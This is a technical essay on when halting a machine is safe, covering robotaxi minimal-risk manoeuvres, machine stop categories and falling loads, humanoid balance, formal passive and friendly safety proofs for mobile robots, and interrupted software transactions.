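Cruise described the pull-over as an attempt to reach a *minimal risk condition*. The term comes from J3016, the vocabulary of automated driving published by the engineering association SAE International. J3016 defines it as "a stable, stopped condition" to which a person or the automated system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not go on (quoted in Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*).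 The driving that brings the vehicle to this condition is a *minimal risk manoeuvre*. EU Regulation 2022/1426 defines the manoeuvre as one aimed at minimising risk in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition. The international standard ISO 23793-1:2024 distinguishes stops in the lane from stops on the road shoulder.

J3016 defines the minimal risk condition in terms of crash risk. A car that stops in front of an ambulance may therefore meet the definition even if the delay harms a patient.

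"Minimal" is also relative to the options the car has left. The car should choose the option with the lowest risk, but that option is acceptable only if its risk is below some limit, and every option may exceed it. In the worked example at the start, stopping in the lane had an expected loss of 20. If driving on has an expected loss of 30 and the car cannot reach the kerb, stopping in the lane is the minimal risk option, but it is still unacceptable if the limit is 5.

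Brettin and colleagues therefore avoid calling a minimal risk condition safe. They follow earlier work that reserves "safe state" for states that pose no unreasonable risk. They also point out that a manoeuvre cannot minimise risk if it ignores the vehicle's surroundings, even if the vehicle happens to end up in a good place.

Cruise had its own ranking of faults, based on how well the car could still drive. With a moderate fault, the car would pull over to a safe location. With a worse one, it would slow gradually while steering out of places such as junctions, and with the worst, it would stop quickly in its lane. The ranking is a sensible way to choose among manoeuvres, but it doesn't account for how dangerous the resulting stop is, because a car with a total failure stops in its lane whether the road is empty or full of fast traffic.

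### Energy and time

The basic case for stopping is that a stationary car has no kinetic energy to put into a collision. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so even slowing from 30 mph to 15 mph removes three quarters of it. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) criticizes how automated cars stop, but accepts this reasoning for a car with a mechanical failure or with sensors impaired by bad weather. It recommends that such a car stop as soon as possible and wait until the problem is resolved.

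Stopping also gives a car more time. At 19 mph it covers 28 feet every second, and its software has to act on whatever information it has. Once the car has stopped, a remote worker can look through the cameras, a passenger can report a problem and a rain shower can pass. The Cruise car gained this time by braking but gave it up within a twentieth of a second.

Both arguments have limits. At its top speed during the dragging, the car had about a sixth of the kinetic energy it had when it hit the woman, but it could still do serious harm. Stopping also removes only the car's own energy. If a car keeping pace with motorway traffic at 60 mph stops in its lane, the car behind goes from having almost no relative speed to approaching at 60 mph. At that speed, the car behind has nearly six times the energy it would have at 25 mph on a city street.

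Some members of Brettin's group had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted. They concluded that, on their assumptions, stopping this way can be unsafe, so safety depends on how the car stops as well as where.

### Rules that end at the standstill

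A stopped car eventually has to leave. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) reviewed European, German, Swiss and American requirements and the main safety standards, and found that most of the rules end when the car reaches a standstill, with no detailed procedure for returning it to traffic or taking it away for repair.

EU law allows a fully automated vehicle to leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks or a human operator has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. ISO 23793-1 requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes operation. But Kröger and Brettin found nothing on what to do when the cause persists, or when the car has lost only part of its equipment, such as a backup power supply. The EU leaves the procedure to the manufacturer's operating manual.

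The right next step depends on why the car stopped. A car that stopped for heavy rain may be able to drive on when the rain ends, while one with a failed power supply may need repair first. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons for stopping. Many can arise in conditions the car should be able to handle. These include an accident, a software error, a gap in radio coverage, flash ice and an object on the road. Others arise because the car reaches the limits of its *operational design domain*, the roads, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. The rest are surprises, such as a hazard that the designers foresaw but underestimated.

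For five of these reasons, they built *scenario trees* in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight knowledgeable participants. Each tree starts with the cause of the stop and branches at yes-or-no questions until each branch reaches an outcome. In most cases, the car could reach a minimal risk condition. In some, it would have kept driving while violating traffic rules or its own design limits. Many branches ended with the car temporarily returning to traffic to reduce the risk, sometimes with part of its driving system still broken.

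The questions have no probabilities attached, so an operator can use the trees to find possible outcomes but not to work out which option has the lowest expected loss. A small group working on five causes will also have missed some branches. Still, the exercise is convincing evidence that "stop safely" is too short an instruction, because the same stop can call for different actions afterwards.

An operator can usually leave the car where it is, return it to normal traffic or let it limp to a better place. If the car has stopped in a motorway lane, the fast traffic is a strong reason to move it. But the connection could fail during the move, a damaged car could swerve into the next lane, and other drivers may not expect a stationary car to set off. A car on the hard shoulder may be better off staying there even after the fault has cleared, since it would have to rejoin fast traffic from a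 standstill. On slower roads, a car at the side can usually wait while the operator arranges a recovery.

Kröger and Brettin accept that sometimes every option will be unacceptable. They also question handing the hardest cases to a remote human, when a common argument for automated driving is that it removes human error. The operator may have been idle for hours, may have several cars to deal with, and depends largely on the stranded car for information. They expect that better software could take over more of this work, but they think outside help will remain indispensable while automated cars are being introduced. Their analysis covers private cars, though they note that fleets have further problems, such as a shoulder too small for several vehicles.

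### How often, how risky and for how long

Kröger and Brettin cite a 2021 proposal by Gyllenhammar and colleagues for judging whether a minimal risk condition is acceptable. It takes account of how often the vehicle performs minimal risk manoeuvres, how risky its stopping place is and how quickly someone resolves the stop. This improves on asking whether a car can stop, because it includes the period after the stop.

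One simple way to combine the three is to multiply them. If a car makes f stops per 10,000 miles, and each causes a loss of r per minute for T minutes, the expected loss per 10,000 miles is f × r × T. Using the numbers from the first worked example, one stop causes a loss of 20 in the lane and 1 at the kerb. A car that always reached the kerb could therefore stop ten times as often as one that always stopped in the lane and still cause half the loss.

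The Cruise collision shows that this product omits the risk of getting to the stopping place. If that risk adds a loss of m per stop, the total becomes f × (m + rT). Suppose that pulling over normally has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a serious injury, and that such an injury is as bad as blocking a lane for 100,000 minutes. Then m is 1, and stopping at the kerb has a total loss of 2, compared with 20 for staying in the lane. If the car has just hit a pedestrian and the chance is 1 in 100, m is 1,000, and the car should stay where it is. A fixed rule, whether to pull over or to stay, would be badly wrong in one of these cases.

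Putting real numbers into such a formula is hard. Tandon and colleagues compiled a table of eleven entries on automated vehicles, mostly from news reports, a hearing and official documents. In 2024, several robotaxis in Austin, Texas, pulled over in severe weather, as they were supposed to, but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026, a robotaxi in the same city stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle until first responders moved the robotaxi. Another entry describes a food delivery robot that got in the way of a fire engine.

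Four of the eleven entries in the table, which is headed as a list of stopping incidents, describe vehicles that moved when they should have stayed put or kept away. One entry describes a vehicle that crept forward during a police stop, another a vehicle that drove away from police officers, and a third vehicles that drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires. The fourth is the Cruise dragging. Elsewhere in the paper, Tandon and colleagues blame a sudden stop for the injuries of a pedestrian whom an automated car ran over and pinned. If they mean the Cruise collision, Exponent's timeline contradicts them, because the extra harm came when the car moved off after its first stop.

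The table shows that these failures happen, but the authors chose the cases from public reports, and five of the eleven entries come from a single hearing. It contains no mileage and no count of uneventful stops, so it can't be used to estimate f. It also doesn't compare stopping with driving on. In the Austin storm, robotaxis that kept going might have crashed, and that might have been worse than a partly blocked ramp.

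The cases are more useful for thinking about T. In several of them, the delay lasted because people at the scene had no quick way to move the vehicle. Tandon and colleagues recommend teaching automated cars to follow gestures and spoken instructions from police officers and other responders. A car that could do this might clear a lane in seconds without waiting for a remote worker, though its makers would have to prevent strangers from directing it.

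On some roads, an automated car may have no acceptable way to stop. Kröger and Brettin suggest that the car should keep off such roads, even if it can drive on them without difficulty. Brettin and colleagues apply the same idea to remote driving. In their example, a car reaches roadworks that its own software cannot handle, and a remote operator guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer control the car, and the software is outside the conditions it was designed for. They propose allowing remote driving only where a separate system on board could still bring the car to an adequate stop. The decision to enter the roadworks would then depend on what would happen if the car had to stop inside them.

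## Robots that hold loads or balance

A car that has stopped on level ground needs no power to stay there, but a robot arm holding an engine above the floor must keep supporting it with its motors or a brake. Stopping the arm removes its kinetic energy but leaves the energy stored in the raised load. If a 100 kg engine hangs 1.5 metres up and the supporting force disappears, the engine hits the floor at about 20 km/h.

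Gravity is one of several things that keep acting after a machine stops. A saw blade coasts on its momentum, a compressed spring can snap a clamp shut, trapped air can still push a piston, and a hot oven keeps heating whatever is inside. The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 requires crop sprayers not to lose pesticide while the spraying function is off.

So the value of halting for such a machine depends on what its motors and brakes do once the commands stop.

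### Three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power supply of the actuators, the parts that move things, such as motors. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises them, using the name of the European edition:

- **Category 0:** the actuators lose power at once. The stop is "uncontrolled", meaning that the motors no longer help to slow the machine.
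- **Category 1:** the actuators keep their power until the machine has stopped, then lose it.
- **Category 2:** the actuators keep their power during the stop and afterwards.

According to the *Product manual* for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, a category 1 stop uses the arm's own motors to brake it and cuts the power after about a second.

Cutting power immediately can make a machine take longer to stop. A saw without a mechanical brake might coast for 60 seconds after losing power, even though its motor could brake it in five. A category 1 stop keeps the power on for those five seconds and then cuts it, so the danger ends 55 seconds sooner.

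The categories also have different consequences for whatever the machine is holding:

| | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded vertical axis | The load drops until the brake grips | The motor stops the load, the brake closes, then the power goes off | The motor goes on holding the load |
| Part on a vacuum gripper | The arm jolts, and the part falls once the vacuum has leaked away | The arm stops smoothly, but the part can still fall later | The pump keeps running and the part stays on |
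| Part in a clamp | A spring-closed clamp keeps its grip, while one that needs air or current may open | The same, but the arm is already still | The clamp keeps its grip |

The vacuum entries apply only if the stop also switches off the pump, which depends on the wiring. A suction cup 10 cm across with a vacuum of 60 kilopascals pulls with about 470 newtons, four times the weight of a 12 kg part. If the pump stops and the vacuum halves every ten seconds, the part falls after 20 seconds. By then, someone may have walked up to the machine because it appeared to have stopped safely. A valve that seals the cup would slow the leak. A spring-closed clamp would avoid it, but would also stay closed on a trapped hand when the power is off.

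### How far a load drops

A vertical axis is a part of a machine that moves up and down, such as the lifting column of a robot that handles engines. When the axis is stopped, usually only the brake inside the motor holds it up, according to *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021), guidance from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers. Electric current holds this kind of brake open and a spring closes it, so it works without power, but the load falls during the moment the brake takes to close.

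In free fall, a load that starts from rest drops a distance d = ½gt² in time t, where g is 9.81 m/s². The load drops about 5 cm if the brake takes 0.1 seconds to hold and about 20 cm if it takes 0.2 seconds, because doubling the time quadruples the distance. A load already moving down at 1 m/s would drop another 10 or 20 cm, respectively.

These figures assume that the load stops dead when the brake grips, but a real brake still has to slow it. DGUV recommends regular tests in which the closed brake must withstand 1.3 times the torque of the load. A brake that only just passes has a surplus of 0.3 times the load's weight with which to slow it, so the load travels a further d/0.3 before it stops:

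| Delay before the brake grips | Free fall | Speed when the brake grips | Further travel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 5 cm | 1 m/s | 16 cm | 21 cm |
| 0.2 s | 20 cm | 2 m/s | 65 cm | 85 cm |

This is close to a worst case, because friction and motor inertia slow the fall of a real axis, and many brakes are stronger than the minimum. But it shows why a brake that can hold a load may be poor at stopping a falling one. DGUV warns that passing the static test does not prove that a brake still stops a moving load as well as it should.

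Catching moving loads also wears out the brake. Festo, which makes linear axes, tells customers that these holding brakes are unsuitable for braking moving masses. Each category 0 stop of a moving load therefore slightly weakens the brake that has to hold the load next time. DGUV prefers category 1 for routine and emergency stops if the risk assessment permits it. In a category 1 stop, the brake closes on a load that is already still, so the load barely drops.

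A brake can also fail if oil gets onto its friction surfaces, and on a belt-driven axis, the load falls if the belt snaps, however good the motor's brake is. DGUV calls for the brake to be tested at least every eight hours or once a shift where a worker might reach under the axis. If a test finds a fault, the axis should move to a safe position, as far as it still can, before anyone goes near it. This movement is recommended because a halt with the load in the air would depend on the faulty brake.

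For maintenance, DGUV recommends propping up the axis or lowering it to its end position, and locking the mains switch off. An axis at the bottom of its travel cannot fall any further, so this state is close to the standard model's absorbing state with zero reward, but the machine needs power to reach it.

### Leaving the power on

A category 2 stop avoids the drop by keeping the motor powered so it can hold the load. However, this leaves the motor and its drive electronics live near people, and a fault in the electronics can move the arm when everyone thinks it has stopped.

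Whether a powered hold or a brake is riskier depends on why the machine stopped. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, requires typical high-risk safety functions to meet a reliability level called performance level d, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE. This level allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Suppose a powered hold fails once per million hours, and a brake fails once in every 100,000 times someone relies on it. If a worker reaches under the load for ten minutes during a routine pause, the powered hold has a 1 in 6 million chance of failing, which is 60 times lower than the brake's.

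The failure rate from normal operation no longer applies once someone has pressed the emergency stop, because people press it when something has gone wrong, and sometimes the fault is in the controller or the drive. If that is true in 1 emergency out of 100, and the fault then moves the arm half the time, the powered hold fails in 1 emergency out of 200. That makes it 500 times as dangerous as the brake.

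An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment, according to a manual from the motor maker JVL that cites the standard. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, also rules out category 2 for shutdowns when there is danger. A category 1 stop is a compromise because it relies on the drive for about a second and then on the brake.

A robot can also combine the two methods, so that either the motor or the brake can hold the load. Their failures are not fully independent, because a power cut disables the motor and leaves only the brake. Where people have to stand underneath, DGUV therefore allows a holding brake combined with safety-rated drives only if there is extra protection against power failure. A second brake or a mechanical counterweight still works without power.

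### Rules for emergency stops and power failures

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. The EU's July 2026 changes to its AI rules did not move that date, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), but requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will now come through the Regulation itself.

Under the Regulation, an emergency stop must end the dangerous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". These requirements can conflict, because cutting the power at once is the quickest response to a moving arm but can make it drop its load. ISO 13850, the international standard on emergency stops, similarly requires that the stop not create further hazards. The European Union also exempts machines on which an emergency stop device would not lessen the risk, for example because it would not shorten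 the stopping time.

After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy to the actuators concerned. If it has to keep them powered for operational reasons, it must monitor and maintain the stop. A power failure must not lead to a hazardous situation. In particular, neither a moving part nor a piece the machine is holding may fall. A stopped part must also not drift from its position in a way that creates a risk.

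These rules treat a machine without power as potentially dangerous and some movement as part of stopping. If power steering fails, the driver must still be able to steer until the vehicle stops. A remote supervisor of an autonomous machine may start it, stop it, or move it to "a safe position and a safe state".

The Regulation sets goals and leaves the means to the designer. For a robot bolted to the floor, well-known means include brakes, counterweights, and spring-closed grippers. The IEEE study group quotes similar guidance for robot grippers from ISO/TR 20218-1, which warns against losing the load when power fails. The group adds that following this guidance may be straightforward for an arm on a fixed base, but that a humanoid can fall over if it loses power at any moment.

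### Why a two-legged robot falls

In the usual safe state for a fixed arm, brakes lock every joint and the power is off. According to the IEEE study group, however, designers of humanoids must generally assume that the locked pose is unstable.

A simple model shows how little time there is. An *inverted pendulum* is a mass on top of a rod that can tip about its lower end. For a small lean θ, measured from the vertical, gravity makes the lean accelerate in proportion to its size:

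θ″ = (g/L)θ

Here L is the height of the mass above the pivot. If the robot starts at rest with a lean of θ₀, the solution is

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t√(g/L))

With the centre of mass at 1 metre, √(g/L) is 3.13 per second, and a lean of 2 degrees grows as follows:

| Time after the power goes off | Lean |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 2° |
| 0.5 s | 5° |
| 1.0 s | 23° |
| 1.09 s | 30° |

After the first moments, the lean grows nearly exponentially, so starting closer to upright helps very little. Starting at 1 degree instead of 2 delays reaching 30 degrees by only about 0.2 seconds.

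The model treats the foot as a point, so it overstates the risk of a fall for a robot standing still with locked joints. A lean of 2 degrees shifts the centre of mass by only 3.5 cm, so it may still be above the feet, and the robot may stay up. If the ankles go limp, or the centre of mass is already past the edge of the foot, the robot falls much as the model predicts.

A walking robot falls sooner because its momentum carries it forward. If it is moving at 1 m/s and loses power just as it passes upright over one foot, the same equation gives a lean of 30 degrees after 0.4 seconds. To stop without falling, it must take at least one more step, placing its other foot about 32 cm ahead of its centre of mass (its speed divided by 3.13 per second).

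The average humanoid on the market is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, according to the IEEE study group. A 66 kg mass falling 1 metre releases about 650 joules. In the pendulum model it hits the floor at 4.4 m/s, and the head moves faster. The group warns that a robot of this weight could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath. Cutting power to a balancing robot is therefore itself dangerous unless the area around it is clear.

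### Standards for balancing robots

Existing standards mostly leave this problem out. BSI, the British standards body, noted in its summary of the proposal for a new standard that the driverless-truck standard ISO 3691-4 excludes actively balancing robots and that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of mobility. The IEEE study group found only one safety standard that does not exclude actively balancing robots, the American R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots. That standard addresses only tipping caused by a payload that is too heavy or too far from the base. For personal care robots, ISO 13482 refers to stability tests for wheelchairs.

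The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. In June 2026 the standard was a committee draft under consultation. Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3 said in a talk reported by ZDNet Korea (2026) that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish in about May 2028. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not cover a humanoid in somebody's home.

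Safety engineers usually measure risk by how many dangerous failures a part has per hour, but the IEEE study group argues that this measure suits balance poorly. A robot can fall with every part working, because someone bumped into it or the floor was slippery. The group would rather measure how often a robot succeeds at a given task under given conditions. A robot's hourly rate of falls depends on how often it gets bumped as much as on the robot itself. One that recovers from 99.9% of bumps will fall about once in three years if it gets one bump a day, but once in ten days if it gets 100.

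Nobody has yet published a standard test for robot stability. The IEEE study group recommends a suite of tests that vary the task, the surroundings and the disturbance, followed by minimum scores for safety. It also wants robots to measure their own stability as they work, so that they can switch to a safer mode before they fall. But it warns that recovery movements can create new hazards, since a robot that flings out an arm or takes a quick step to avoid falling may hit somebody.

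### What makers do now

A category 1 stop for a humanoid would keep the motors on until the robot has crouched or sat down. Neura Robotics, a German company, has a similar approach for its 80 kg robot, the 4NE1. Its founder, David Reger, says in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* that if the robot detects a problem, such as a knee that stops responding, it tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. This should keep the fall within a smaller area than toppling over at full length. This is the company's own description, and independent tests would be much stronger evidence.

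It is usually better for a robot to stay powered if it can still control its fall. Suppose that cutting the power always makes it fall, while a two-second crouch works in 95 emergencies out of 100. Crouching then prevents 95 falls, but it keeps the robot powered for two more seconds in every emergency. Those seconds add little danger if the robot is standing near someone, but a lot if its arm is crushing a person's hand. In that case, it would be better to cut the power to the arm at once and keep the legs balancing, which requires separate circuits for the arm and legs.

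Mint mentions a humanoid that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance. Somebody needs to be able to stop such movements quickly, but a robot that goes limp beside a child may fall on the child. Humanoid makers told Mint they knew of no deaths or serious injuries caused by these robots. This is weak evidence of safety, since few humanoids work near people yet.

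Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, an article linked to the safety-controller company Fort Robotics, argues that robots should slow down, change route or pause where possible instead of defaulting to a full emergency stop. This makes physical sense for a robot that is working properly. But a paused humanoid still needs power to balance, and it relies on the same sensors and software that may have caused the problem. Somebody still needs a way to stop the robot when those fail.

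A simpler remedy is to keep people away from the robots. Agility, an American company, has robots working inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory. If a robot loses power while nobody is in the cage, it can damage itself and its load but is unlikely to hurt anyone, so cutting power immediately is again a reasonable emergency stop. But the cage keeps the robots from working in the same spaces as people, which is much of the reason for building a humanoid.

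## Proving a mobile robot safe when standing still is not enough

A wheeled delivery robot that loses power on a level floor stays upright and in place, but people can still walk into it and faster vehicles can hit it. One definition of safety in collision-avoidance research doesn't count collisions that happen while the robot is standing still, which amounts to valuing every stop at zero. A stricter definition requires the robot to stop early enough for others to avoid it.

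### Inevitable collisions

A collision can become certain well before it happens. LaValle's textbook on planning, in the section *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a large wall. In *Inevitable collision states*, Fraichard and Asama (2004) define such a state as one from which the robot eventually collides with a fixed or moving obstacle, whatever trajectory it follows.

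A halted robot has only one possible trajectory, staying where it is, so more states are inevitable collision states for it than for a robot that can still drive. For example, a working robot on a railway track can leave when a train is a minute away, but one with a flat battery can't.

To recognise all these states, a robot would have to know how everything around it will move for the rest of time. In *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios*, Maček, Vasquez and colleagues (2009) conclude that nobody can guarantee absolute safety, because a robot's sensors cover only part of its surroundings and it can predict only a limited time ahead. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012), in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views*, reach the same conclusion for robots that see only part of an unknown environment. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*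 describes a method that achieves safety for ever in two special cases, but notes that this is impossible in general.

Caution about inevitable collisions can also stop a robot from getting anywhere. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues write in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that so many states in a crowd may lead to a collision that the robot has to stop and wait too often. They instead estimate the probability of a collision from each state and let the robot accept some risk.

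### Passive and passive friendly safety

Maček and colleagues were developing navigation software for SmartTer, a self-driving passenger car in Switzerland. They complained that designers of collision-avoidance methods seldom stated what they meant by safety or when their methods would provide it. Because absolute safety was unattainable, Maček's team defined two weaker levels.

*Passive safety* means that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. A state is passively safe if the robot can brake from it and stop before any collision.

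Under *passive friendly safety*, the robot will be at rest and the other party will have had time to stop. The braking manoeuvre must therefore stay free of collisions for longer, for the robot's braking time plus the longest braking time of any moving object nearby.

Maček and colleagues explain the difference with a railway track. Under passive safety, a robot may drive onto the track as long as it could stop before a train hit it. Suppose the robot moves at 2 m/s and can stop in one second over 1 metre, while the train approaches at 20 m/s. A gap of just over 21 metres is enough for passive safety, although the train will hit the robot if the robot stays there. If the driver takes a second to react and the train slows at 1 m/s², the train needs another 220 metres to stop, so friendly safety requires a gap of 241 metres.

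Passive safety places no condition on a robot that is standing still. Like the zero-reward convention, it treats a stop on a railway track as no worse than a stop in an empty yard. Friendly safety accounts for part of what happens after the robot halts, namely the seconds in which somebody already approaching either stops or hits it.

### What the machine-checked proofs cover

Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer (2013), in *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles*, turned both definitions into theorems and proved them with KeYmaera, a program that checks every step of a proof about systems that combine software with physical motion. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, extended the work to further kinds of safety and more realistic robots. A proof covers every situation that the model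 allows, whereas test drives can reveal a fault but can't rule one out, because they cover only the situations that somebody tried.

The model repeats a short cycle. An obstacle, such as a person or a vehicle, picks any direction and any speed up to a limit V. The robot then brakes as hard as it can, stays put if it has already stopped, or chooses a new curve and accelerates. It may accelerate only if every obstacle is far enough away. Both then move for at most ε seconds, the longest the robot ever takes between decisions.

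To prove that the robot is always safe, the authors find a condition that holds at the start and that no cycle can break. For passive safety, the condition is that a moving robot is always further from every obstacle than

v²/2b + V·v/b

where v is the robot's speed and b its braking in m/s². The robot needs v²/2b metres to stop. Stopping takes v/b seconds, in which the obstacle can come V·v/b metres closer. KeYmaera carried out 85% of the proof steps in the 2013 paper automatically, but the authors had to supply conditions like this one themselves.

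A robot that wants to accelerate needs more room, because it might not get to revise its decision for ε seconds. If its greatest acceleration is A, its distance d from the obstacle must satisfy

d > v²/2b + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)(A·ε²/2 + ε(v + V))

The last term accounts for the distance the robot and the obstacle can travel during the delay, plus the extra distance the robot needs to brake because it is moving faster by then.

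Friendly safety adds the distance that the other party needs to stop. If they take τ seconds to react and then slow down at b_o, the condition becomes

d > v²/2b + V·v/b + V²/2b_o + τV + (A/b + 1)(A·ε²/2 + ε(v + V))

The 2013 theorem on friendly safety has two parts. First, a moving robot always keeps far enough from an obstacle that, if the robot braked to a stop, more than V²/(2b_o) + τV would still separate them. Second, an obstacle at that distance from a stopped robot can stop without touching it. The theorem does not require the obstacle to stop. If it keeps going and hits the robot, Mitsch and colleagues blame the obstacle and still consider the robot safe.

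The proof of the second part is weaker than it looks. In both papers, the model of an obstacle trying to stop limits its speed but not how hard it can brake, so the obstacle could stop almost instantly. The distance condition is still right, but it follows from school mechanics rather than from the machine-checked proof. A person who reacts in τ seconds and then slows at b_o covers τV + V²/(2b_o) before stopping.

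The 2016 paper also proves that the robot remains passively safe if its position or speed measurements are slightly wrong, if its brakes are weaker than expected, or if obstacles change direction between its decisions. Measurement errors and weaker brakes each increase the required distance. A position error of up to 10 cm, for example, adds 10 cm. Mitsch and colleagues expect these extensions to work for friendly safety too, but they prove them only for passive safety.

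### A robot and a person in a corridor

A simplified case shows how much extra distance friendly safety requires. Suppose a robot moves at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², and a person walks towards it at 1.5 m/s. The robot reacts instantly, so ε is zero and the last term disappears from both conditions.

The robot takes one second to stop and covers 1 metre. The person covers 1.5 metres in that second, so passive safety requires a gap of 2.5 metres. With exactly that gap, the person reaches the robot just as it stops, and would walk into it if they had not yet begun to slow down.

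If the person takes 0.5 seconds to react, they cover another 0.75 metres before slowing down. Slowing at 2 m/s², they then need about 0.56 metres to stop. Friendly safety accounts for what happens after the robot stops, so it requires about 1.3 metres more, or 3.8 metres in all.

A robot pays this price by driving more slowly. With the same person approaching, it can go no faster than this:

| Distance to the person | Top speed under passive safety | Top speed under friendly safety |
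|---|---|---|
| 1.25 m | 1.2 m/s | 0 |
| 2.5 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.1 m/s |
| 3.8 m | 2.7 m/s | 2.0 m/s |

In a corridor where people often pass within a metre, the friendly robot would have to wait until they had gone. That may be acceptable if it delivers parcels at night, but in a busy hospital it could spend much of the day standing in the way.

Real robots also need time to react. If this one decides ten times a second and can accelerate at 1 m/s², the last term adds about half a metre to both distances. A slippery floor that halved the robot's braking would matter more, raising the distance required for passive safety from 2.5 metres to 5, and for friendly safety to 6.3.

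The friendly distance is larger than necessary if the person is paying attention, because the calculation assumes that they react only once the robot has stopped. If they react when the robot starts to brake, they need 1.3 metres and the robot needs 1 metre, so the passive distance of 2.5 metres is already enough. The extra distance protects people who notice the robot late.

The original definition by Maček and colleagues is stricter still. It requires the manoeuvre to stay free of collisions for the robot's braking time plus the other party's, even if the other party never slows down. In this example, the two times add up to 2.25 seconds if the person's braking time includes their reaction. The person could walk almost 3.4 metres in that time, so the robot would need a gap of about 4.4 metres. Maček and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative.

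### When the assumptions fail

All these guarantees depend on the limits the designer chose for people's behaviour. If the robot keeps the friendly distance of 3.8 metres but the person is running at 3 m/s, the two will collide just before the robot stops, so even passive safety fails. If the designer raises V to 3 m/s, friendly safety requires 7.8 metres at the robot's usual speed. The robot would then have to crawl whenever anybody came within 4 metres, although hardly anyone runs in the corridor.

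Mitsch and colleagues suggest setting V from the distribution of speeds, for example at two standard deviations above the mean, and accepting a probability of safety instead of a guarantee. If walking speeds follow a bell curve, about 2% of people walk faster than that. This is probably the better approach in most buildings, but the designer then needs good measurements of how people move there.

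The reaction time is harder to justify than the speed limit, because it is counted from the moment the robot stops, on the assumption that the other party can see it. Suppose a robot breaks down 1 metre beyond a blind corner. The nearest person is 50 metres away, so the stop easily satisfies the condition for friendly safety. When that person later turns the corner at 1.5 m/s, they need 1.3 metres to stop but have only 1. They hit the robot at about 1.1 m/s, and the same can happen to everyone who comes after them. Stopping half a metre further from the corner would prevent these collisions, but the condition does not favour that position over the original one.

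People must also be willing to stop. If one person in 100 is looking at a phone and doesn't notice the robot, the other 99 can still avoid it under friendly safety, which is a large improvement over stopping in front of them. The remaining person walks into a stationary robot. Under the definition used in the proofs, that collision does not make the robot unsafe, because the person could have stopped. The value of halting must still include this collision, because the person may be hurt whoever is to blame.

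The 2016 paper also defines *passive orientation safety*, which further narrows a robot's responsibility to the obstacles it can see. The robot must be able to stop within the area it sees, but if something hits it from behind, the other party is at fault. This makes sense in traffic lanes, where drivers expect to keep their distance from the vehicle ahead. It also lets a robot steer away from someone close behind it, where passive safety would make it stop. But a robot with poor sensors is responsible for fewer obstacles, so a designer who used this standard alone would have little reason to add a rear camera.

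### Stops that cause harm without a collision

In all these definitions, the only harm is a collision, so a robot can satisfy friendly safety and still stop where it blocks the way. Suppose a robot 60 cm wide breaks down in a hospital corridor 2 metres wide. If it stops in the middle, it leaves 70 cm on each side, which is too narrow for a bed 1 metre wide. If it stops against the wall, it leaves 1.4 metres and the bed gets through. Both stops are equally safe by the definition, because the people pushing the bed can brake in time, but stopping in the middle keeps a patient from reaching the operating theatre.

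The same goes for a robotaxi in front of an ambulance or a robot in a fire exit. Friendly safety concerns only whether the other party can stop, so it requires no estimate of how long either machine will stay there.

Mitsch and colleagues do consider delay elsewhere in their paper, where they prove that a robot can get across an intersection as well as avoid collisions there. An obstacle that stopped in the middle could block the robot forever, so they have to rule that case out, which they do by requiring the obstacle to keep moving at some minimum speed. An obstacle that is 10 metres from the crossing point and never moves slower than 0.5 m/s gets there within 20 seconds. At a minimum of 0.05 m/s, the robot might have to wait 200 seconds, and if the obstacle is allowed to stop, there is no limit on the wait.

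The assumption is reasonable for a proof about one robot and one passing vehicle, but it would not have held in the San Francisco blackout, when stopped robotaxis blocked one another.

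## Transactions and software agents stopped halfway

A program that moves money can stop between two steps that must both happen. Suppose it transfers £500 from Ann to Ben by subtracting the money from her account and then adding it to his. If it halts after the first step, neither of them has the £500. The balances stay as they are, but other programs keep using them. Ann's rent payment may bounce that night because her balance is too low.

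Banks prevent this by making the transfer a *transaction*, a group of steps that is *atomic*, meaning that either all of them take effect or none does. Before a database changes a balance, it writes the old and new values to a log on disk, and once the whole transfer is ready it adds a commit record. If the computer stops, a recovery program reads the log when the computer restarts. It completes the transfers that have a commit record and undoes the rest, so Ann gets her £500 back.

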